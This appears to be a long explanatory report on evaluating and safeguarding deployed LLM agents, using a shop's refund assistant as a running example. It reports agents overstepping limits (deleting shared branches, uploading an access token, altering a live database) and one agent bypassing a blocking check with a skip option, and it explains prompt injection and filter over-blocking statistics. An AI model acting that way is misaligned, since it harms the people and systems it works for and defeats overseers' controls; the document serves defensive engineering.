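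The researchers gave the system's reports to human experts, who used them to modify an agent's harness. The agent's score rose by 30.4 percentage points over the original version, compared with 16.2 points when experts used reports from the strongest alternative system. But these were benchmark tasks, which already had graders to tell success from failure. The shop would first have to decide which conversations count as failures, so its support lead would still have to read and label some.

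### Evaluation of deployed agents

In the survey of deployed agents by Pan and colleagues, 23 of 31 respondents (74%) used human checking, 16 (52%) used LLM judges and 13 (42%) used rule-based checks. Twelve of the 16 who used LLM judges combined them with human checking.

In the interviews, every team with a judge also had people review outputs. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and the teams sent experts all the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, a team could miss errors in high-scoring responses.

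Five of the 20 interviewed teams had a benchmark, and all five had built their own. One had experts label the correct answers from scratch, and the other four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. Some of the 15 teams without one had practical reasons, such as an agent that worked differently for each client, which made a standard set of test cases infeasible.

Pan and colleagues link the months two teams spent collecting and labelling data to a lack of public data in regulated fields. Feedback from use can also arrive late. A team that runs an AI agent for insurance may learn about a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Developers of coding agents get feedback sooner because they can compile the code and run its tests within minutes.

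A company may also build its evaluation system long after release. Bolt, which makes a coding agent, already had many users when it started building one. It took three months to build a system that combines code analysis, browser tests and LLM judges. Anthropic argues that teams with evals can upgrade to a new model in days, while others face weeks of testing.

Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, describe how Descript tests its video-editing agent by replaying real users' projects and grading the results against rubrics. With this system in place, the company gets figures on quality, cost, speed and errors for each model change in under six hours. That time does not include writing the rubrics or deciding what to do about a low score.

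## Guardrails, permissions and human approval

Evaluation can show that the refund assistant gets 14 of 200 stored requests wrong, but it doesn't prevent wrong refunds. Teams add three kinds of mechanism outside the model to prevent or contain such failures. Filters check the model's input or output text. Limits restrict what the system can do, whatever the model writes. Human approval holds an action until a person confirms it.

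| Mechanism | Example at the shop | Main work to build it | Main cost of running it | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A small model blocks threatening messages | Writing the policy and collecting test cases | An extra model call per message, and complaints | Blocks harmless messages and misses harmful ones |
| Limit | The refund function can't pay more than $100 | Designing narrow tools and permissions | Updating permissions as the product changes | Another route to the same action has no limit |
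| Human approval | Staff confirm refunds above $100 | A way to pause the run and show the evidence | Staff time and customers' waiting time | The reviewer approves without looking closely |

### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

The shop could write "Never refund more than $100" in the system prompt, and the model would usually obey. But the model receives that instruction as text, along with the customer's message and anything the agent has read, and all of it influences the output. A customer could write that a manager has raised the limit, or a web page or file could contain hidden instructions for the agent. Both are forms of prompt injection, the use of text to make a model depart from its developer's instructions.

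A check inside the refund function compares the amount with the limit of 100 before any money moves, and no wording in the conversation can change that comparison. If the model broke a limit written only in the prompt once in every 10,000 refunds, the shop would pay 100 excessive refunds in a million. With the check, it would pay none unless the code had a bug.

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared code branches, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. In a related example, a check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check, so such limits are reliable only if the agent can't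 turn them off.

Code can enforce a rule only if it can check whether the rule was followed. An instruction such as "Refund customers who deserve it" has to stay in the prompt, because no function can measure who deserves a refund. A limit also has to cover the harm it is meant to prevent. A cap of $100 per refund would not stop five refunds of $90 to the same customer, so a shop may also need a cap per customer.

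At Microsoft, Nahar and colleagues found that guardrails sometimes gave people a false sense of security. For example, one engineer counted the model's training and an instruction not to answer legal questions as guardrails, but the researchers counted only filters on inputs and outputs. Another engineer said that rare inputs could make a model reveal all of its instructions, and that such behaviour had surprised the team several times.

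### How a filter decides

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-based filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. A model processes each request with a description of what the agent should handle and outputs a single token, allow or block. The same model checks the agent's reply before the customer sees it.

Most of the work of building this filter goes into describing permitted and prohibited requests. An LLM reads the agent's code, tools and product requirements and drafts a list of permitted requests. The team then runs the filter in shadow mode, which records its decisions on real traffic without enforcing them, and adds legitimate requests missing from the list. A second list, of prohibited requests, covers known attacks and, if the product team wants, harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for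 medical advice.

Pal and colleagues compared these lists on a benchmark covering four kinds of agent, including a banking assistant and a travel assistant.

| What the filter received | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted requests and replies | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
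| The same list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of prohibited requests and replies | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of attacks does little to stop out-of-scope requests, because those requests look normal. For example, a banking assistant should refuse a request to book a flight, even though a travel assistant should accept it. The results probably overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers based the correct answers on the same list of permitted requests that they gave the filter, and a language model or fixed templates produced most of the messages.

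The filter delays every request and reply. Uber wanted 90% of filter calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this consistently over the network, so Uber runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, took a median of 81 milliseconds but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set. The model Uber chose took 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100%. It also let through 15% of a set of general attacks, more than any of the four alternatives (7–12%), so Uber accepted more missed attacks in exchange for blocking fewer customers.

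Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the filter blocks under 1% of legitimate interactions and allows under 2% of prohibited ones. But it checks only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, not the tool calls in between. A similar filter at the shop could stop a rude reply but would not detect the refund the assistant had already issued.

### The arithmetic of overblocking

Even a small error rate affects many people when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose the shop receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It stops 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 harmless requests, more than ten for every harmful one it stops, so only 8.7% of the blocked requests are harmful.

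The assumed 1% is realistic and may be low. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, an open safety filter from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%). At that rate the shop would block about 18,300 harmless requests. More than half of the prompts came from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, but Llama Guard also rejected 1.37% of the other prompts.

Filters' error rates also vary with the subject. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters on medical questions. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma both blocked over 98% of the harmful ones, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones and ShieldGemma 1.3%. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a version of Llama Guard caught 85% of one set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless cases. It caught only 54% of instructions planted to mislead an agent, while wrongly blocking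 10% of harmless cases. The shop can't rely on a vendor's published rates, because its customers use words like "exploded" and "killed" in ordinary complaints.

### Thresholds and complaints

Developers have to decide how cautious to make a filter, since a stricter one misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. In auto mode, Claude Code uses a classifier in place of a person to approve riskier actions, such as running commands. Anthropic built the classifier with a fast stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower stage that reasons about whatever the first one flags. The fast stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

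These rates come from a coding agent, but applying them to the shop's million requests shows what is at stake in the choice.

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's filter | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| With the rates of Anthropic's fast stage | 934 | 66 | 84,915 |
| With the rates of both stages | 830 | 170 | 3,996 |

Adding the second stage would avoid blocking nearly 81,000 harmless requests but let through 104 more harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, but a blocked customer may leave. The 17% miss rate is also a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%, because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test.

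Complaints mostly reveal one kind of error, because honest customers may complain when a filter blocks them, but nobody reports a harmful request that succeeded. Random samples have the same weakness. If the shop's support lead reads 200 blocked requests, she will find about 183 that the filter should have allowed. The 50 harmful requests that got through are among 989,060 allowed ones, so she would have to read nearly 20,000 to expect to find one.

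In the Microsoft survey, 44.2% of respondents had adopted extensive guardrails, a category that includes format checks, and 36.4% had set up automatic alerts for problems. An interviewee told Nahar and colleagues that their team didn't understand how sensitive its own guardrails were. The team received feedback, including a public post by a heavy user, that a feature was blocking too much.

Uber's process shows how much work continues after launch. A stronger model judges a sample of production traffic without access to the filter's decisions. People then review the cases where the model and filter disagree, along with some where they agree. Uber uses one list of attacks for all its agents, while each product team maintains its own list of permitted requests. Each proposed change to these lists has to pass three sets of tests: clear cases, attacks and examples from real traffic. After a person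 approves the change, the team runs it in shadow mode, then in a limited release, before releasing it to everyone. Uber keeps the previous version in case it needs to revert the change.

### Limits on what the system can do

Limits restrict the effects of the model's text without changing the text itself. The shop could give the assistant a database account that can read orders but not change them. Instead of a general payment tool, it could provide a function that refunds one item from one order. It could also cap total refunds at $2,000 a day, so that a fault that refunded every $62 kettle would stop after 32 payments. The cap could also block legitimate refunds on a day when a whole shipment arrived broken, so somebody would have to monitor the cap and be able to raise it.

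Pan and colleagues found several such limits among the 20 teams they interviewed:

- Six teams gave agents read-only access, so the agents could propose changes but not make them.
- Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments. A code migration agent tested its changes in a copy of the system, and the team merged them only after automatic checks.
- One team put a layer of simplified functions between the agent and its production tools.
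- One team gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get round them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

The interviewed teams put correctness and output quality before security, and relied largely on restricted access to keep their agents safe. Some also released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there were less serious and experts could catch them. Restricting access protects systems from unwanted changes better than it protects confidential data, because an agent that can't alter a customer's record can still show it to the wrong person. In the survey, 20 of 29 respondents (69%) said their deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

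A sandbox limits the files a program can reach and the servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why it needs both limits. If an attacker takes control of an agent with open network access, the agent can send private keys to an outside server. A compromised agent with open access to files can escape the sandbox and gain network access. Within these limits, the agent can work without asking for permission at each step. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

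The work a sandbox saves has to outweigh the work of maintaining it. Engineers must configure the sandbox for each new capability, and giving a task access to the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that any permitted outgoing connection can leak what the agent can read, and that an agent can still damage a project folder it has permission to write to. In Claude Code, the sandbox for shell commands does not cover the product's own file tools.

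Teams also limit how long an agent works alone. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 60 respondents reported how many steps their deployed agents ran before a person intervened. For 68% it was at most ten, and for 47% it was fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. One team's insurance agent, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

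A step limit gives people regular chances to notice a problem, but it doesn't account for the risk of each step, and an agent can issue a wrong refund in a single step. Practice may also have changed since the survey closed in October 2025. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) promotes leaving coding agents to work for hours on large tasks, which would be impractical if a person had to approve every command.

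### Human approval and the reviewer's attention

Human approval can catch errors that no rule describes, but only if the reviewer has enough information and pays attention. For a $450 refund, the shop would need to show its staff the customer's message, the photograph, the order and the relevant policy. A screen that showed only "Allow refund?" would be easier to build but nearly useless. Each review takes staff time and makes the customer wait, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the amount at stake.

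Approval prompts in coding agents often omit important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows the script to run any code it contains.

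Repetition also wears down attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

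Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that asking for approval more often may not make it safer.

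Developers' own accounts support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, without close review. People who reviewed code carefully were not clearly different, with 64 of 105 (61%) doing so, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67%). Knowing about the risk was evidently not enough to make people check, since 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved such actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one.

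Supervision is also tiring. Sixty-three percent of respondents rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, although 83% said agents reduced their workload. Only 53% restricted what their agents could access, although doing so would reduce the number of actions that need supervision. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers and did not aim for a representative sample, so the percentages describe this group and not developers in general.

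Repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue, so Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise toolmakers not to treat them as a stable preference. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. It also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer such actions than either approval of each action or review by a model.

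*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, in which products ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to read the plans, though they may reject one because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger. A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so the shop would still need an enforced limit on the refund itself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

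### Controls and tests in 157 open-source projects

Dai and colleagues examined 157 open-source agent projects that had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. They searched the code, settings, documentation and tests for ways an agent could affect other systems and for controls on those actions.

Of the 148 projects in which the agent could run commands on the host computer, 137 (92.6%) had approval or authorisation controls and 103 (69.6%) had sandboxing or another form of isolation. The approval category is broader than human approval, since it includes requiring a program to present an access key.

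Tests of how agents respond to attacks were much rarer than ordinary tests. A project can appear in more than one row.

| Type of test | Projects, out of 157 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection or similar adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a mechanism was visible, so a sandbox setting counts as sandboxing even if it would fail to contain a determined attacker. The review lists Browser Use, a web agent, as having tests that check whether it filters out sensitive values, but the study of ten agents' harnesses found that its code missed secrets inside nested lists. The count can also miss controls that a company may run on its own servers, because these never appear in the public code. The projects lean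 towards coding and browser agents, so they provide less evidence about customer service.

The main weakness the researchers identified was uneven coverage. In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent could do similar things through several routes, such as a command line, a plugin and a browser, and a control on one route might not cover the others. At the shop, the $100 limit might apply to the chat assistant but not to a nightly job that clears old complaints and calls the payment system directly.

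Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects rather than to one interface, and writing a test that fails if somebody removes the control. The shop could put its limit in the only function that can move money. Its test would try to refund $450 without approval through the chat, the staff tool and the nightly job, and pass only if all three attempts failed.

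## Why a working first version comes quickly and reliability takes longer

In *Musings on Building a Generative AI Product* (April 2024), LinkedIn engineers described how they built an assistant that answers members' questions about jobs and posts. They reported that they achieved 80% of the basic experience they wanted in the first month, then spent four more months trying to get past 95% of the full experience.

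LinkedIn's engineers built the basic framework in a few days. It chose which agent should handle the question, gathered information, and wrote the answer. The first two steps mostly involved choosing between known options, so the engineers could tune them against sets of examples. Writing the answer took most of the work, because LinkedIn wanted more than 99% of answers to be great. Quality scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The engineers had also underestimated how hard it would be to detect and reduce hallucinations (statements that a model makes up).

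LinkedIn's percentages describe how much of the intended product was complete, not how many answers were correct. The 80% refers to a basic experience and the 95% to a full one, so some of the four months may have gone into features that the basic version didn't have. The engineers wrote only that they were attempting to surpass 95%, but later accounts describe it as achieved. Huyen, in a January 2025 list of common mistakes in building AI products, wrote that LinkedIn had surpassed 95%, and The Decoder's *LinkedIn shares insights into the challenges of putting LLMs to work* reported that it had reached 95%.

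The standard also rose during the project. Juan Bottaro, one of the engineers, told CIO Dive that the evaluation criteria "grew and grew" because they were hard to write down. An early prototype told some users that they were a bad fit for a job, which could be correct but didn't help them. After the team decided that answers should also be constructive, a reply that would have passed in the first month could fail in the fourth. Bottaro added that a product that fails badly about one time in five is acceptable for many uses, but was not for LinkedIn.

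This is one team's experience with the models of 2023 and 2024. Some of its work, such as repairing malformed outputs, would take less time now.

### Other accounts of the slowdown

A startup that makes AI sales assistants told Huyen that getting from 0 to 80% took as long as getting from 80% to 90%. Its agent confused similar tools and didn't always keep to the tone specified in the prompt. Extra planning steps made it more accurate but slower. If the percentages are success rates, the second period still cut the failure rate in half.

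Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal, wrote in 2024 that generative AI makes it very fast to build 90% of a solution. He found the last 10% "much more fickle" than a normal engineering problem, though he said his own inexperience might be the reason. Two teams told Pan and colleagues that they had needed months to collect evaluation data, which suggests that this last stage was still slow in 2025.

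Some kinds of reliability come quickly. LinkedIn's repair code and prompt hints nearly eliminated malformed outputs, because a few common mistakes caused most of them. Engineers also have more reason to write about a product that gave them trouble than about one that worked within weeks, so published accounts can't show how common the slowdown is.

### Many rare kinds of failure

Suppose the refund assistant fails on 20% of requests, and the failures are of 100 different kinds. The most common kind occurs twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on, so each kind's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. The relative frequencies add up to

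1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19

Fixing the ten most common kinds of failure removes about 56% of failures. Fixing the next ten removes only another 13%, about as much as fixing all of the 50 rarest kinds.

| Requests handled correctly | Kinds of failure fixed so far | Fixes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | – |
| 90% | 7 | 7 |
| 95% | 27 | 20 |
| 99% | 77 | 50 |

If every fix took half a day, the team would reach 90% within a week and need another seven weeks to reach 99%. The later fixes would probably take longer, because somebody has to find each failure first. The most common kind of failure appears in about one request in 26, while the 50th most common appears in about one in 1,300. At three minutes per trace, the support lead would read for about 65 hours, on average, before seeing that 50th kind once.

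Progress slows because some kinds of failure are more common than others. If all 100 kinds were equally common, every fix would remove the same number of failures and progress would be steady. The slowdown also depends on each kind needing its own fix, but a better model or a correction to the order lookup might remove 20 kinds at once.

The 1/rank pattern is an illustrative assumption. LinkedIn's quality scores fit it, but they also fit other explanations. A team can check its own distribution of errors with the counts from error analysis, although a sample of 50 traces will reveal few of the rare kinds of error.

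### Small improvements are hard to detect

Early changes to a product often have effects that anyone can see. Later changes have smaller effects, which chance variation can hide. If a team tests two versions on separate random samples, the number of cases it needs for each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The factor 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. The team accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

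Small improvements take many more test cases to detect than large ones. Telling a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 cases per version, while telling 90% from 92% takes about 3,200. If a person needs three minutes to grade each case, grading both versions takes eight hours for the first comparison and 320 for the second. LinkedIn's annotators could evaluate up to 500 conversations a day, so grading 6,400 would take them nearly 13 days at that rate.

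An ordinary round of grading took LinkedIn at least a day, so a developer who waited for the grades before making the next change could make at most about 85 changes in four months, one per working day.

The shop can reduce the number of cases it needs by running both versions on the same requests. Most requests have the same outcome with either version, so the comparison depends only on the requests whose outcomes differ.

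| How the team compares 90% with 92% | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Separate samples | About 3,200 per version |
| Same cases; the new version corrects 3 in 100 and breaks 1 in 100 | About 780 |
| Same cases; the new version corrects 2 in 100 and breaks none | About 390 |

A paired comparison helps less when a change fixes many cases and breaks many others. The rule that asked customers for a photograph corrected nine of 200 stored requests and broke six. A rule that made no difference on average would produce a split at least that uneven about 61% of the time by chance. The shop would need about 2,600 stored requests to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, assuming the same proportion of cases changed.

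Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a test of n cases finds no failures, the team can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 200 successful conversations with injured customers, the assistant might still mishandle up to 1.5% of such conversations. The shop would need about 3,000 successes in a row to lower that limit to 0.1%.

These numbers depend on the chosen error rates and assume that the cases are independent. They matter most when people have to grade the results. If code can check the outcome, 3,200 cases may require some money and computing time, but nobody has to read them. A team also doesn't need statistics to justify every fix. Restoring a missing returns link is plainly right, and the engineer can test it on a handful of requests that need one.

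### Errors over several steps

If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). A three-step demonstration would succeed about 86% of the time. For the ten-step task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time, and a 99% success rate would require about 99.9% per step. A product can therefore become less reliable as its developers add features, even if every new step works as well as the old ones.

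The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If a model failed at every step on 5% of requests and never failed on the others, each step would succeed 95% of the time, and so would the whole task. Agents can also recover from mistakes. If errors were independent but the harness or the model repaired half of them as they occurred, each step would in effect succeed 97.5% of the time and a ten-step task 78% of the time.

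Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how well agents recover when faults such as failed API calls and authentication errors are injected into their tool use with a probability of 20%. Most models' accuracy hardly changed on customer-service tasks and stayed close to normal on harder research tasks. But these faults often produce an error message, whereas an agent that looks up the wrong order gets a normal reply and so has less reason to try again.

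*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) provides some evidence that longer tasks fail more often. One agent completed all its scheduling tasks, which averaged 2.1 tool calls each, but succeeded in 87.5% of runs on travel tasks, which averaged 5.4. The travel tasks also required harder decisions, such as finding the cheapest flight, so the number of steps may not be the cause.

Long conversations can lower success even when the task stays the same. The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability* describes a study by Microsoft and Salesforce that tested 15 models in over 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance fell from around 90% when models received the whole task at once to around 65% when they received it over several turns. The likely cause was how models handle incomplete information, rather than independent errors adding up.

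### Fixes that break other cases

As a product improves, it has fewer failures left to fix and more working cases that a change can break. For example, each revision of a refund prompt might fix 20% of the requests that currently fail and break 2% of those that succeed.

| Correct before the revision, out of 1,000 | Corrected | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 80 | 12 | +68 |
| 800 | 40 | 16 | +24 |
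| 900 | 20 | 18 | +2 |

Accuracy stops rising when a revision breaks as many cases as it corrects. If each revision corrects a share c of failures and breaks a share b of successes, the limit is c / (c + b), here 0.20 / 0.22, or about 91%. Halving b would raise the limit to about 95%.

A team could get past the limit by rejecting revisions that do more harm than good, but only if it could recognise them. When accuracy is 90%, the average revision in this example raises it by 0.2 percentage points and changes the outcome of 3.8% of cases. Even with paired comparisons, the team would need about 75,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. It would do better to look at the individual cases that broke and adjust the revision until they work again.

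Mitra and Mahmud's experiments confirm that a revision can correct some cases while breaking others, although the balance between the two varied widely across tasks. They allowed at most three rounds of revision, so their results don't show whether a product's accuracy levels off after months of changes.

LinkedIn's engineers compared their work to "tweaking rules in expert systems". Expert systems are an older kind of program that makes decisions with hand-written rules, and a new rule can conflict with an old one. The comparison is the engineers' impression of the work and doesn't measure how often a change broke something that had worked before.

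### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents with 80% accuracy can differ in reliability. One might always succeed on the same 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first gets all five attempts right on 80% of tasks, but the second does so on only about 33% (0.8⁵).

The steady agent is easier to improve because a developer can reproduce its failures, find what they have in common, and send similar requests to staff until the problem is fixed. The erratic agent's failures may not recur when the developer tries to reproduce them.

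Gupta tested agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each agent attempted every task twice under each set of conditions. Code checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking.

The Gemini agents succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording. When Gupta reworded the tasks, adding irrelevant details and corrections partway through, the agents succeeded in 141 (88.1%). Users write this way, so a demonstration with carefully worded requests will make an agent look better than it is.

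On the travel tasks without injected faults, one agent succeeded in 87.5% of runs but succeeded in both runs on only 75% of tasks. If the runs were independent, it would have succeeded twice on about 77% of tasks. Gupta states that single-run results overestimate reliability by 20–40%, but the detailed results show smaller gaps. Here the single-run rate is 12.5 points higher, or 17% relative to the 75%. With 20 tasks run twice each, the study shows that the gap exists but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

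Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran a larger study. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The second, from the τ-bench benchmark, has 26 airline customer-service tasks, including refunds and cancellations. The original set had 50, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24.

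The researchers repeated each task and also tried five rewordings, injected faults, and changes to data formats. They set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from the way the providers run the models. They scored the agents on four qualities:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, steps and costs.
- Robustness: whether performance holds up when wording, tools or data formats change.
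- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are.

The outcome part of the consistency score is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. If an airline agent approves the same refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in two, the score is 0.04. A preprint of the study gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, so its consistency figures are too low. The researchers have since corrected the formula.

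They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of progress in accuracy. Robustness to technical faults was already high, but sensitivity to wording still varied greatly between models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### How newer models compare

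The scores for three of the models come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching entries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The paper describes five runs of each task, but all three models' scores fit three runs of the 26 tasks exactly, so the task counts below assume three runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks that always succeeded | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks that always failed |
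|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

Claude 3 Haiku looks fairly consistent because it failed most tasks every time. The consistency score rose by only 0.034 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, which corresponds to a single task. A shop choosing a model would care more about the share of tasks that always succeed, which rose from about half to about 70%.

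GPT-5.2 had more tasks that always failed than tasks with mixed results, while GPT-5.5 had more with mixed results. If the same happens in products, a better model will remove many of the failures that developers can easily reproduce and leave them with the erratic ones. The numbers are too small to establish this, though. Reasoning settings may also explain part of the difference between the two models, since Princeton tested another version of GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning.

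Toloka, which sells data and evaluation services, argues in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (2026) that failures are mostly stable. It reports that a retry tends to produce the same wrong answer, and that models from competing companies fail the same tasks in the same ways. The best model in its tests reliably completed 52% of routine business tasks. Stable failures would be easier to study but would make retries useless, so a team needs to run its own failed cases several times to find out whether its failures are stable.

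Progress was slower on open-ended tasks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Princeton gives GPT-5.5 an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and later models may behave differently.

Unpredictable failures would do less damage if the agent expressed less confidence when it was likely to be wrong, because the harness could then send those cases to staff. In comparisons between a successful airline task and a failed one, GPT-5.5 had expressed more confidence in the successful task 72% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 57%, and guessing would give 50%. Even at 72%, many failures would be among the cases where the agent expressed high confidence.

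An agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, so better models might eventually make separate work on reliability unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring consistency, but argue that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep giving them harder tasks. The airline results partly support both sides. A more accurate model succeeded every time on more tasks, but still had mixed results on about one task in five.

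### What is common to all software

Programmers knew about the slow final stage long before language models. Jacob (2020) traces a joke about it through a 1985 column by Jon Bentley to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs: the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. Yan, in *Patterns for Building LLM-based Systems & Products*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that it is easy to demonstrate a self-driving car going round a block, but turning it into a product takes a decade.

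Ordinary software also has rare bugs and fixes that break other features, but a developer can usually confirm a fix with one repeatable test. Confirming a fix to a language model's behaviour may take dozens of runs.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | In ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Many rare kinds of failure | Arithmetic, if the 1/rank pattern holds; the pattern is conjecture | Rare bugs are also slow to find |
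| Small improvements are hard to detect | Arithmetic, if the cases are independent | One repeatable test can often confirm a fix |
| Errors add up over several steps | Arithmetic, if the steps are independent; measured recovery from faults shows that they often aren't | Most steps fail so rarely that ten together are still dependable |
| Fixes break other cases | Measured in short experiments; a lasting limit on accuracy is conjecture | Also common, but repeatable tests catch many regressions |

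LinkedIn's account doesn't break down how much of the four months went to each of these causes, to adding features, or to agreeing on what a good answer was.

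## How the division should differ between products

A product that can tolerate more failures than LinkedIn's assistant needs a different division of effort, but practitioners disagree about where to start. Some evaluate systematically from the beginning. Others release an early version to a few users and learn from how it performs, or restrict the system so that fewer failures matter.

### Evaluating from the start

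Before a product exists, a team can turn its requirements into test cases. Anthropic warns that a team that waits will have to work out what success means from a system already in use. Writing test cases also exposes disagreements. Two engineers may read the same refund policy and expect different replies to a customer who wants to return one cup from a set of six, and they have to choose one reply to write the test. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, calls a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and those whose developers hope for the best.

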